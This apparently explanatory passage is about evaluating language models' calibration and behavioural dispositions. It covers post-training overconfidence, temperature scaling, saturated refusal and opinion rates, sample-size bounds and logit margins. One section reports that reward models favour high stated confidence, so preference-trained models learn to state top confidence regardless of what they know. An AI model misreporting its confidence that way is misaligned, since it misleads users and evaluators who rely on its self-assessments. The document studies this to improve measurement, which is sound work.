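The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.13, so the model's confidence differs from its accuracy by 13 percentage points on average. The model is overconfident in every bin, but the ECE alone doesn't show this because its formula uses absolute values.

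### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, using the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the pre-trained model and 0.074 after post-training. OpenAI also found that the base and RLHF versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so post-training changed the probabilities much more than the number of correct answers.

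An average gap of 7 points still leaves a lot of information in the probabilities. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while answers that GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. The same probability can therefore correspond to very different accuracy in two chat models.

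Sometimes a model's probability is exactly 1, and an evaluator can't compute a margin from it. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o Mini returned a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%.

### Overconfidence and the training stages

*Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with their chat versions on seven tasks. At every size, the chat model had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than its base model, averaged over the tasks.

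They separate two kinds of uncertainty that a token probability mixes together. A model can be unsure which option is right, and it can also be unsure whether to begin its reply with a letter at all:

$$p(\text{letter}) = p(\text{letter} \mid \text{reply begins with a letter}) \times p(\text{reply begins with a letter})$$

The base models put little probability on any of the answer letters when a multiple-choice question came without examples, so they looked underconfident. With five worked examples in the prompt, they answered in the right format and their probabilities were well calibrated. The chat models already answered in the right format without examples, and adding examples did little to reduce their overconfidence.

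He and colleagues then fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama base model to judge whether two questions were duplicates. In one version, the loss counted only the opening bracket of answers such as "(A)", so the model learned only the format. Its calibration on MMLU stayed close to that of the base model prompted with examples. When the loss counted the letter itself, the model became overconfident on MMLU, even though the training was supervised and used a proper loss and no preference data.

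Studies differ on which training stage harms calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning harmed it significantly and that RLHF added little further harm. Nakkiran and colleagues found nearly the reverse in three models descended from Mistral-7B, where the supervised version was better calibrated and the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. The most likely explanation is that a proper loss calibrates a model only on questions like those it trains on. Supervised training on unrelated or badly distributed examples can therefore make a model overconfident on other questions, as the duplicate-question experiment shows. Preference training doesn't guarantee calibration even on the questions it trains on.

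### How far calibration can be restored

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute the overconfidence to preference collapse. In their account, a model learns to put nearly all its probability on one of two responses, and this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model strongly favours one answer letter whether or not it is correct.

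They tried two repairs on four models. The first, temperature scaling, picks the temperature that minimises the ECE on separate questions and doesn't change the ranking of the answers. The second fine-tunes the model on the correct answer letters for 3,000 exam questions. The table gives the results on 2,000 other questions from the same exams.

| Model | ECE after preference training | ECE with temperature scaling | ECE with fine-tuning | Accuracy before and after fine-tuning |
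|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 19.5% | 11.3% | 2.4% | 62%, 64% |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.2% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 43%, 45% |
| Olmo2-7B | 15.6% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 62%, 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 63%, 65% |

These starting values are far worse than GPT-4's 7.4% partly because they cover only the top answer to each question, whereas the GPT-4 plot includes all four letters. When Xiao, Hou and colleagues scored each letter separately, the same models came out at 8.7 to 9.8%. They also picked these models because their calibration was notably poor. The official chat version of Llama-3.1-8B was decently calibrated in their tests, so the table shows how bad the problem can get but is little evidence of how common it is.

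Fine-tuning also taught the models about the subject, and their accuracy rose, so the fine-tuning column doesn't show that the original probabilities were intact. Temperature scaling is better evidence because it can't add knowledge. It removed 42 to 60% of the calibration error, so about half of the miscalibration was uniform oversharpening, which adjusting a single number can correct.

The same temperature doesn't always work as well on other questions. On a separate science exam, the same temperatures reduced Vicuna's expected calibration error (ECE) from 8.5% to 2.2%, but Olmo2's only from 13.3% to 11.6%.

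There was a tradeoff between accuracy and calibration. A variant that also trained on the wording of the questions raised the Tulu model's accuracy to 83%, but left its ECE at 9.0%. Training on calibration error alone pushed the model towards random guessing, with an ECE near zero and 25% accuracy. A model that gives each of four options a 25% probability is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't help identify the right answer.

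### Saying yes and believing yes

Some of what a calibration plot shows as overconfidence may be good behaviour. Suppose a model can reply only yes or no, and is 90% sure that the answer is yes. It does best to say yes every time, which will be right in 90% of such cases. If it said yes 90% of the time and no 10% of the time, it would be right in only 82% ($0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1$). Yet the plot would show the better policy as 100% confidence with 90% accuracy, as though the model had misjudged the question.

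On this view, preference training changes what a model's probability describes. A base model's probability is a forecast of the next piece of text. On factual questions, that forecast can also serve as a degree of belief, meaning the model's internal estimate of how likely an answer is to be correct. A chat model's probability describes its policy, or how often it will say something. The objection is right about this difference, but an evaluator who wanted the degree of belief still can't recover it from the chat model's probability, since a model that always says yes will do so whether its internal estimate for yes is 60% or 90%.

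In theory, at least, the margin keeps a trace of the difference. Suppose that the reference model is calibrated, that a correct answer earns one point, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. The formula for the optimum then gives:

| Degree of belief in "yes" | Margin for "yes" (nats) | Probability of saying "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 2.4 | 91.7% |
| 70% | 4.8 | 99.2% |
| 90% | 10.2 | 99.996% |

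The probabilities cluster near 100%, but the margins keep their order and stay well separated. Someone with enough labelled questions could therefore infer the model's beliefs from the margins. The partial success of temperature scaling suggests that real models retain some of this order.

The recovery works only if training rewards correctness alone, and developers usually reward other things too. In the drug example, suppose a wrong "yes" loses 20 points and any correct answer scores one. If the model is 90% sure that the drug is safe, "yes" scores $0.9 - 2 = -1.1$ points on average and "no" scores 0.1. The same arithmetic now gives a margin of 9.8 nats in favour of "no". The model would nearly always give the answer it considers unlikely, which is defensible given the penalty. An evaluator who read the probability as a belief would wrongly conclude that the model thinks the drug is unsafe,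 although the probability would accurately measure the model's caution.

### Dispositions have no answer key

Expected calibration error can't be computed for whether a model will help write a phishing email or which side it takes on a moral dilemma, because there is no accuracy to compare with the model's confidence. In these cases, the meaning of lost calibration depends on which sense of "disposition" the evaluator is using.

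Losing calibration does not harm measurements of how often a behaviour occurs, because a chat model's probability is the frequency being measured. A base model's probability is harder to interpret. If 60% of texts like the prompt go on to say "yes", a calibrated base model gives "yes" a probability of 60%, and that figure describes the people who wrote those texts at least as much as any leaning of the model.

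The loss of calibration is more serious when measuring how strongly a model leans. The same reward gap produces a wider margin in a model trained with a smaller $\beta$, so margins in nats aren't directly comparable across models. One model may favor refusal by 12 nats and another by 5, even though the first model's raters preferred refusal no more strongly. The margins alone can't show which model had the stronger preference data, or whether the same rewording would shift both models equally.

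*TASR* (Kieback, Amadasun and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem on factual questions. The researchers studied when a system that looks up documents to answer questions should stop searching, and recorded the margin between the two most likely tokens at the start of each answer. On questions that required searching large document collections, the average margin was 9.5 nats for Gemma-4-31B, 4.7 for Qwen 3.6-27B and 3.7 for Devstral-Small-2, but Gemma was the least accurate of the three. When they converted the margins into estimated chances of being right, separately for each model, Gemma had the lowest estimate at 42%, compared with 52% for Qwen and 49% for Devstral.

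That correction relied on having the right answers to 100 questions per model. An evaluator comparing how strongly three models lean towards refusing has no such answers, and the raw margins could be just as misleading.

To recalibrate a chat model, He and colleagues chose the temperature that brought its probabilities closest to its base model's, using five examples per task. This improved the calibration of Llama-2-Chat 70B on every task they tried. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) also uses a base model to recalibrate its post-trained version without labelled answers. Since the matching step needs no correct answers, an evaluator could apply it to refusals or opinions. But it works on factual questions because the base model's probabilities are a good standard for them. On refusals, it would scale away any strengthening of the tendency to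 refuse, even though the developers may have trained for exactly that. Reusing a temperature fitted to exam questions is no safer, since Olmo2's barely worked on a second exam.

Comparing margins between prompts within one model avoids the difference in units between models, but it doesn't remove the mixture of format and content that He and colleagues found. A small probability of "yes" may only mean that the model tends to start its reply with another word.

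### Asking the model how sure it is

Evaluators can ask a model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5 instead of using its token probabilities, even when the developer hides the logits. But preference training shapes these ratings as well as the token probabilities.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour expressed confidence. They appended a random high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3) confidence score to responses from a standard test set and compared the rewards for the two versions of each response. For responses labelled good, the reward model ArmoRM gave the high-confidence version a higher reward 2,884 times and the low-confidence version a higher reward 89 times. For responses labelled bad, the counts were 2,598 and 374. Without confidence scores, ArmoRM rewarded the good response more than the bad one 2,737 times and less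 231 times. When the bad response had a high confidence score and the good one had a low score, ArmoRM rewarded the bad response more 1,754 times and the good one more 1,198 times. A DPO-trained model, which can serve as a reward model, had the same bias in a weaker form.

Training against such a reward model would teach a chat model to state high confidence regardless of what it knows. The ratings from the models that Leng and colleagues examined fit this explanation. The RLHF and DPO models mostly gave confidence ratings near the top of the scale, while the versions without preference training gave more widely spread ratings.

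In the paper's main results, the ECE of stated confidence fell in 13 of the 24 comparisons between a supervised model and its RLHF version. The effect on ECE is therefore less clear than the paper's summary suggests, which describes ordinary RLHF as making calibration worse. Accuracy rose in all 13 of those comparisons. If a model nearly always states high confidence, its ECE falls whenever it gets more answers right, even if its confidence is no better a guide to which answers are right.

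Retraining the reward model to prefer low confidence on bad responses improved calibration, as did adjusting the rewards directly. Adjusting the rewards cut the Llama model's expected calibration error (ECE) on a common-sense test from 0.173 to 0.046 and left accuracy about the same.

The models that Kieback and colleagues studied rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after each answer, and 96.5% of the ratings were 5. The entropy of the ratings was 0.182 nats, out of a possible $\ln 5 = 1.609$. The logit margin still distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. For Qwen, it averaged 6.71 nats on correct answers and 3.96 on incorrect ones.

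The claim that the margin's separation is 40 times better compares its gap of 2.75 nats with the ratings' gap of 0.07 points on a five-point scale. The units differ, so the ratio doesn't mean much. The Brier score, the average squared error of a predicted probability, is a fairer test. After conversion to probabilities, the margin scored 0.199 and the ratings 0.235, against 0.246 for a baseline with no information. By that measure, the margin improved on the baseline about four times as much as the ratings did.

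Kieback and colleagues attribute the saturated ratings to instruction tuning and RLHF, but they had no base models for comparison, and the prompt was part of the cause. When the model had to state its confidence before answering, the share of top ratings fell to 62.7% and the entropy rose to 0.839 nats. Answer quality dropped by 5 to 7 points, but the stated rating became the best single signal for deciding when to stop. An evaluator who finds ratings stuck at the top of a scale should try changing the order of the questions before concluding that the model cannot give graded ratings.

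Labelled data can also correct stated confidence. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), GPT-5-mini's stated confidence on one text-labelling task had an expected calibration error of 0.624. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve from the ratings to the probability of being correct, reduced the error to 0.005. The ratings may still be uninformative, because a curve that assigned the overall accuracy to every item would also have an error close to zero.

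For a disposition, the closest thing to a label is the model's own behaviour. An evaluator can ask a model how often it would refuse a request, then send the request many times and compare the stated rate with the observed one. This check works well when the model refuses 40% or 70% of the time. But if it refuses 100 times out of 100, the result is consistent with stated rates of both 99% and 99.99%. The count therefore can't confirm the self-report in the cases where the evaluator hoped the self-report would add information.

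## Checking whether an evaluation has reached its ceiling or floor

An evaluator can check for saturation from sampled answers alone by asking each question several times, measuring how much the answers vary, then rewording the questions and measuring again. If the answer to nearly every question stays the same, the score has reached its ceiling or floor. The score may still be accurate, so the evaluator then has to work out whether it misses differences that matter.

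### Repeating each question

*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) describes a simple method. The evaluator sends the same prompt many times in separate sessions with fixed sampling settings, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups. After doing this for every question, the evaluator can report the average entropy per question and the share of questions on which every answer was the same.

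Without grouping replies by answer, a completely saturated question can look varied. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked a small model, gemini-3.1-flash-lite, to name the best music album ever in 20 words, its 50 replies at temperature 0.8 contained 23 different texts, but all 50 named *The Dark Side of the Moon*.

A grouping rule can also create a ceiling or remove one. In another test, the same model had to classify a borrower's risk and explain why. Some replies began with the wrong category and corrected it a few lines later. Those replies are marked wrong if the rule uses only the first category given, but the model scores 100% if the rule uses the whole reply.

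Many evaluators have a second model judge the answers, and the judge adds variation too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judges two equivalent grading prompts on ten questions, with 20 trials each. The wording affected how often a judge's verdict flipped and, for several questions, the majority verdict.

The sampling settings need checking as well, because providers don't always apply the temperature users request. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, queried 105 models through a service that forwards requests to many providers. When he requested temperature 0, 47 of the models varied as much as before, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. Settings can also prevent answers from varying. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ten survey questions at deterministic settings, and its answers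 to each question never varied between repeats. They rightly treat that zero as a lower limit on the model's real variation.

They also record the variation as undefined, not zero, when a model refuses to answer. Llama3.1-8B declined two of the questions, on homosexuality and abortion, under every prompt. These refusals are missing data in an evaluation of opinions, but in an evaluation of refusals they are the result, and the refusal rate on both questions is at its ceiling.

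Entropy estimated from a few samples tends to be too low because the samples miss rare answers. With eight answers, the estimate can't exceed $\ln 8 = 2.08$ nats, however varied the model's answers are. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino told the model that the user disliked *The Dark Side of the Moon*, 7 albums appeared in 50 replies at temperature 2, and 11 appeared in 300 replies. The entropy rose only from 1.74 to 1.85 bits (a bit is 0.693 nats) because the extra albums were rare. Entropy is therefore a fairly stable summary of the common answers, but it reveals little about the rare ones that safety evaluators are often looking for.

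### Variation within and across wordings

Repeats of one prompt show only how a model answers that prompt. To separate this from the effect of wording, the evaluator writes $K$ versions of the question, estimates the answer probabilities $p_k$ for each, and averages them to get $\bar p$. The entropy of the average then splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_k \,\|\, \bar p)$$

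The first part is the average entropy within a single wording. The second is the average KL divergence of each wording from the overall average. Suppose three invented models each get ten wordings of a request that they can only refuse or comply with:

| Compliance rate | Pooled rate | Pooled entropy (nats) | Within a wording | Across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on all ten wordings | 1% | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
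| 50% on all ten | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 1% on five, 99% on the other five | 50% | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

The second and third models have the same pooled rate and pooled entropy, but the second gives mixed answers to each wording, while the third is near its ceiling or floor on every wording.

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used both parts to study how 28 models answered 1,367 moral dilemmas. Each dilemma was put in six forms, using three templates and two orders of the options. On dilemmas with an obvious right answer, some models looked uncertain only because their answer changed with the form of the question, while others were uncertain whatever the form. Scherrer and colleagues say that a model like the third in the table, confident in each form but inconsistent between forms, is hard to interpret.

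Claude Sonnet 4.6 never varied between repeats of the same prompt in Nguyen and Ahmad's survey, but its answers on whether homosexuality is justifiable had a standard deviation of 1.23 points on a ten-point scale when the prompt was reworded. Parikh found that swapping in a synonym could create a ceiling. Models answered "diamond" 30% of the time when asked to name a gemstone, while a smaller group of 44 models did so 88% of the time when asked for "a precious stone".

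Nguyen and Ahmad compare variation within a model with the differences between models by adding the standard deviation across repeats to the standard deviation across 30 wordings, then dividing the sum by the standard deviation of the models' average answers. The result was above 1 in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. In those cases, a single answer can't reliably distinguish the model from the group average. An average over many wordings would be more precise, so the differences between models may still be measurable.

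Many studies of prompt wording take only one answer per wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that this can make chance variation look like an effect of wording. *Brittlebench* (2026) ran each reworded question once, so it describes its estimate of the wording effect as an upper bound. This error is small when a model is saturated, because repeated runs would nearly all give the same answer, but the evaluator needs some repeats to know that the model is saturated.

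Once repeats agree, extra samples are more useful if they come from new wordings. For the third model in the table, 100 samples from one wording will give a compliance rate near 1% or near 99%, though the average over wordings is 50%. With 20 randomly chosen wordings and 5 samples of each, the standard error falls from 49 points to 11. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) notes that averaging over more questions, wordings and repeats reduces the variation each one causes. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of the choice of temperature or scoring method, so evaluators should report how their results change with those choices.

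### What zero occurrences can rule out

If a model gives the rival answer with probability $p$, the chance of not seeing it in $n$ independent samples is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives about $3/n$, the highest rate still reasonably consistent with never seeing the rival answer. The margin at that rate is the smallest that the result supports.

| Samples, all with the same answer | Highest plausible rate of the rival | Smallest plausible margin (nats) |
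|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 0.8 |
| 20 | 14% | 1.8 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.5 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 4.6 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 6.9 |

If a rival answer never appears in 300 samples, an evaluator can conclude only that its rate is probably below 1%. To show that a margin is at least 12 nats, the evaluator would need about 490,000 samples without a rival answer. The evaluator could extrapolate from smaller samples, but only by making further assumptions.

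Garcia-Lorite and Merino report a zero of this kind. When they put the user's dislike of *The Dark Side of the Moon* in the same message as the question, the model never named that album in 300 replies. When the dislike came in a separate message, the model named the album in 2 of 50 replies at the same temperature. The first result is consistent with a true rate of 0.9%. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, can't show that uncertainty because no resample of those 300 replies can include the album.

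When samples from many requests are pooled, the bound applies to the average compliance rate, and the rate for a single request can be much higher. If a model never complies in 20 responses to each of 500 requests, those 10,000 responses limit its average compliance rate over the requests to about 0.03%. But the model could still comply with one of the requests 10% of the time, because 20 responses to that request would have a 12% chance of including no compliance.

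Saturation also hides the effect of a change in the prompt. Suppose a new wording pushes the margin 4 nats towards the rival answer:

| Starting margin (nats) | Rival's share before | Rival's share after | Rival answers expected in 100 samples, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 88% | 12, 88 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 27% | 0.7, 27 |
| 8 | 0.034% | 1.8% | 0.03, 1.8 |
| 12 | 0.0006% | 0.034% | 0.0006, 0.03 |

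Suppose a change in the prompt or model shifts the log-odds between two answers by 4 toward the less likely one. If the favored answer led by 2, its probability falls from 88% to 12%. If it led by 12, the rival answer's probability rises 55-fold, from about 6 to 335 in a million, but 100 samples would still contain no rival answers 97% of the time.

### Saturation in published evaluations

OpenAI encountered the problem early, in a test that treated low entropy as a sign of bias. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF. They tested it on pairs of sentences that differed in a detail such as a name or pronoun ("he" or "she" for a mechanic). They computed an entropy in bits from the probabilities the model gave the two sentences. By their definition, an unbiased model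 has no preference between the sentences and scores the maximum of 1.

The table gives the average entropy for the largest models on CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 such pairs. The prompt contained either no instruction, an instruction to be respectful and unbiased, or one to be as biased and offensive as possible.

| Model | No instruction | Respectful | Biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.410 | 0.362 | 0.353 |
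| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.241 | 0.204 | 0.187 |
| InstructGPT | 0.413 | 0.243 | 0.205 |

Without an instruction, InstructGPT scored about the same as GPT-3. When told to be respectful, it became much more certain. Its entropy fell from that of a 92/8 split to that of a 96/4 split, which counts as more bias on this test. Telling it to be offensive had almost the same effect. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the instructed models seemed more certain of their choices whether or not those choices were stereotyped.

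Entropy ignores the direction of a preference, so a model that always prefers the stereotyped sentence gets the same score as one that always avoids it. A better test would record which sentence the model prefers and by how much, then average these margins with their signs so that preferences in opposite directions cancel out.

Opinion surveys have a related problem. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US public opinion polls and recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer letter. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on one option. For example, it put more than 99% on approving of Joe Biden. The same RLHF-trained model hadn't collapsed onto a single number when Conjecture asked it for a random one, so a model's entropy on one kind of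 question is a poor guide to its entropy on another.

Santurkar and colleagues scored each model by how closely its probabilities matched the public's answers. For a question with two options, the score is 1 minus the difference between the model's and the public's shares for either option. If the public splits 60/40, a model that chooses the majority answer 99.9% of the time scores 0.60, while a model that favors the minority answer, splitting 40/60, scores 0.80. A low score can therefore mean that a model favors unpopular answers or that it chooses popular ones too consistently.

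"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" tested whether text-davinci-003 had a real political lean or only left out the disagreement within political groups. It adjusted each group's answer distribution so that most of the weight fell on the group's most common answer. The model's answers on contentious topics then resembled those of liberals and moderates. The model therefore had a real lean and also left out the disagreement within those groups, but the original score combined the two effects.

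Parikh's census covers many more models and much simpler questions. He asked each of the 105 models to name a member of a category in one word, using 96 prompts such as "Name a tree" and running each eight times. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of all answers. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and "hammer" made up 95% for tools. When asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

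These figures pool all the models, so they reflect agreement between models as well as repetition within each one, and one can be high while the other is low. One DeepSeek model, v3-0324, gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, while its successor v3.2 did so in only 7. Both were trained from the same base model, so the difference comes from later training. Even eight identical answers are weak evidence about any one category, since they are consistent with the model giving a different answer 31% of the time.

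For comparison, Parikh used published data on the first answer US undergraduates gave for 20 of the categories. On average, the most common answer made up 36% of people's answers and 69% of models'. Only 31% of people said "oak". Each student answered once and each model eight times, but repetition within models doesn't explain the gap. When Parikh counted one vote per model in the 14 categories with full human data, the most common answer received 75% of models' votes and 34% of people's.

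The census also suggests that at least some of this narrowing sharpens preferences that base models already have. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the entropy of answers fell from 3.19 bits in the base model to 1.35 after supervised fine-tuning, then only to 1.09 by the end of training. Part of the first drop came from the model learning to answer questions at all. But when Parikh compared the probabilities of the most popular answers in each category, the base model ranked the overall favourite first in 68% of categories, the same share as after fine-tuning.

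*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* tested the advice models give on personal dilemmas, such as whether a manager should admit to being afraid of layoffs. Ten people chose between two actions in each of 2,262 scenarios, and 25 models gave 20 free-form answers to each at temperature 1. Where people divided about evenly, more than 91% of a model's answers to a scenario favored the same action on average. A model equally likely to choose either action would have averaged about 59%, rather than 50%, because the measure counts whichever side is larger.

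Different models also tended to choose the same side. With one answer from each of ten models, agreement never fell below 83%, compared with about 62% expected by chance if the models were undecided. The prompt required models to commit to one action, which ruled out hedging, but a model could still have chosen different actions each time or disagreed with other models.

Scherrer and colleagues found in 2023 that most models were uncertain about ambiguous moral dilemmas. Their study pooled answers over six question forms, so a model that changed its answer with the form counted as uncertain, while the later study repeated a single prompt. The difference in results could come from this change in method, from newer models being more decisive, or from both, and the pooled figures are not enough to tell how much is due to the models.

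### Whether the ceiling hides anything

The softmax function gives every token a probability above zero, so a model sampled at temperature 1 has some chance of producing any answer, unless the sampler discards unlikely tokens. Saying that a model "never" gives an answer therefore has to mean that it gives the answer less often than some rate the evaluator considers negligible.

Changing the prompt to favour the rival answer is the most direct way to find out whether a ceiling hides anything. In Garcia-Lorite and Merino's album test, adding "I love music" led the model to choose *The Dark Side of the Moon* 50 times out of 50. When the prompt instead stated a taste for The Kinks and included the word "underrated", the model chose a Kinks album 50 times out of 50 at two of the three temperatures. These unanimous results all have zero sample entropy, so none of them shows how easily the answer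 could change.

If the answer doesn't change, the evaluator needs to know whether the new prompts could have changed it. Trying them on other models is one way to find out. If the same prompts make several models comply and one model still refuses every time, that model probably has a wider margin against this kind of pressure. If the prompts don't change any model's answer, they may be too weak. Even a successful test covers only the kinds of pressure it includes, as the earlier sycophancy results showed.

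Evaluators can also check whether a comparison between models holds after removing saturated results. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) did this for a multilingual mathematics test on which a quarter of the combinations of model and language scored above 90%. After removing saturated results, the paper attributed roughly a quarter to a third of an apparent effect of model size to the ceiling and the rest to a genuine effect. The strictest version of the check kept only 20 of 46 models. Only three of the remaining base models had been run both with and without reasoning, down from 11, so the paper drew no conclusions about reasoning from them. With preference-trained models, an evaluator who removes every saturated question may have almost no questions left.

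In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), eight models graded 20 texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note saying that the text was a revision and had received a low score before. Seven of the eight gave lower scores with the note. The ceiling might have caused this, since a score near 5 can fall much further than it can rise. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 60 combinations of model and text that averaged between 3.0 and 4.5 without the note, where scores had room to move in either direction. Scores fell in 50 of the 60, and the average change was −0.23, so the ceiling alone doesn't explain the result.

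For one text, they also recorded the probability of the score's first digit. Without the note, GPT-4.1 at temperature 0 gave the text a 5 every time, although "4" had a probability of 7.4%. With the note, the probability of "4" rose to 100.0%. For Llama-3.3-70B, it was 100.0% both with and without the note. That figure can't visibly rise, so the note may have had no effect on Llama or may have widened an already large margin.

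Sometimes a ceiling is caused by the question rather than the model. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) asked models to rate themselves on several ten-point scales. They gave the top confidence rating 37.3% of the time, but the lowest effort rating, the equivalent extreme, only 6.0% of the time. On tasks where the confidence ratings were more spread out, they also better separated correct answers from incorrect ones. Asking a different question about the same thing may therefore reveal differences that were not visible in the first set of answers.

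Extreme scores don't always mean the test is faulty. In one part of the experiment in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), every sycophancy score was at either the floor (45.8%) or the ceiling (54.2%). Their average would suggest moderate sycophancy, which no model showed. The experiment included instructions meant to produce extreme scores, so the paper doesn't treat them as a measurement failure. Scores at both ends also give some reassurance that the test isn't stuck at either one.

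### When a saturated score is the right answer

For many decisions, only the frequency matters. A company that wants to know how often its assistant will refuse a certain request can send the request under the same conditions as its customers, including the system prompt, temperature and reasoning settings. If the assistant refuses all 3,000 times, the compliance rate is probably below 0.1%. The company doesn't need to know whether the margin is 8 nats or 12 unless the difference would affect its decision.

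Failures too rare to appear in 3,000 samples might still matter if a product handles enough requests. A rate of 0.1% means up to 1,000 failures in a million requests, while a margin of 8 nats means about 335 and a margin of 12 nats means about 6. Whether 335 failures are tolerable depends on how much harm each one does. For harmless mistakes, 3,000 clean samples may be more than enough, but for help with a weapon they may be far too few.

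Customers also phrase requests differently. The 0.1% limit applies to real traffic as a whole if the 3,000 samples are different requests drawn at random from it, but only to a single prompt if they are repeats of that prompt. Random sampling from traffic also weights each phrasing by how often the product's current customers use it. Someone trying to defeat the refusals will search for the wording that the model refuses by the smallest margin, and an average over ordinary customers is weak evidence of how the model will respond to that wording.

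Developers may also want a model to be consistent, and users value consistent answers. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* presents its comparison with people as a diagnostic and doesn't argue that an assistant should vary its advice to match the public's divisions. But the paper warns that if a model advises millions of people and always takes the same side of a divisive question, it will push them all in the same direction. That concern depends on how often the model gives the advice, so a saturated score is the relevant evidence, whatever the size of the margin behind it.

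## Reading a graded leaning from token probabilities

If a developer releases a model's logits, an evaluator can tell a refusal margin of 8 nats from one of 12. A single forward pass gives the margin, which would take hundreds of thousands of samples to estimate by counting. The calculation is short, but careless choices can shift the result by several nats.

### The procedure

The evaluator gives the question a fixed set of answers, usually two, asks for a single letter or word, and ends the prompt just before the answer. Yao and colleagues, for example, put the question in the user's message, begin the chat model's reply with "Answer:", and read the logits for the next token.

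Several tokens can stand for the same answer, such as "A" with and without a space before it, so the evaluator adds up their probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured how 12 models trade risk against return. They found seven tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary that read as "A" once spaces and capitals are ignored. (One of them is the article "a", which could cause trouble after some prompts but is an unlikely continuation of "I choose Option".) The margin is then

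$$g = \ln \sum_{t \in \mathcal{A}} p_t - \ln \sum_{t \in \mathcal{B}} p_t$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{B}$ are the sets of tokens that express each answer. The evaluator should also report how much probability falls outside both sets. In Buchanan and Foster's test, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 put 24% of its probability on tokens that were not valid answers, and the margin leaves those cases out.

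For answers longer than one token, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) sums the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens, including the end-of-text token, and subtracts one sum from the other.

The order of the options can strongly affect the margin. When Buchanan and Foster offered models two identical portfolios labelled A and B, Qwen 3 14B's typical preference for one label was equivalent to about 7.6 nats. To correct for this, the evaluator asks the question in both orders and averages the two margins for the same answer. A bonus for the first position raises that answer's margin in one order and lowers it in the other, so it cancels in the average if it is the same size both times.

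In this invented example, a model judges whether an action is acceptable, with and without a user's objection to it:

| User's view | Letter for "acceptable" | Probability of A | Probability of B | Margin for "acceptable" (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | A | 90% | 7% | 2.55 |
| Not stated | B | 55% | 40% | −0.32 |
| Objects | A | 68% | 28% | 0.89 |
| Objects | B | 86% | 11% | −2.06 |

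The average margin is 1.12 nats without the objection and −0.58 with it, so the objection shifted the margin 1.70 nats towards "unacceptable". The first order alone would have given a margin of 2.55 nats without the objection, more than twice the average.

It's important to average the margins rather than the probabilities. If a model favours an answer by 12 nats in one order and 2 in the other, the average margin is 7. Averaging the probabilities gives 94%, which corresponds to a margin of only 2.8 nats, because the probability scale compresses the stronger preference.

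In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) tested order corrections on 41 open-weight checkpoints and 12 benchmarks. One correction multiplies an option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order, which for two options gives the same choice as averaging the margins. It removed about a third of the cases in which reordering the options changed a model's answer. Another correction, which estimates the model's bias toward each option letter and divides it out, removed almost none of them. But the first correction made some answers consistently wrong, so a more stable measurement isn't necessarily more accurate.

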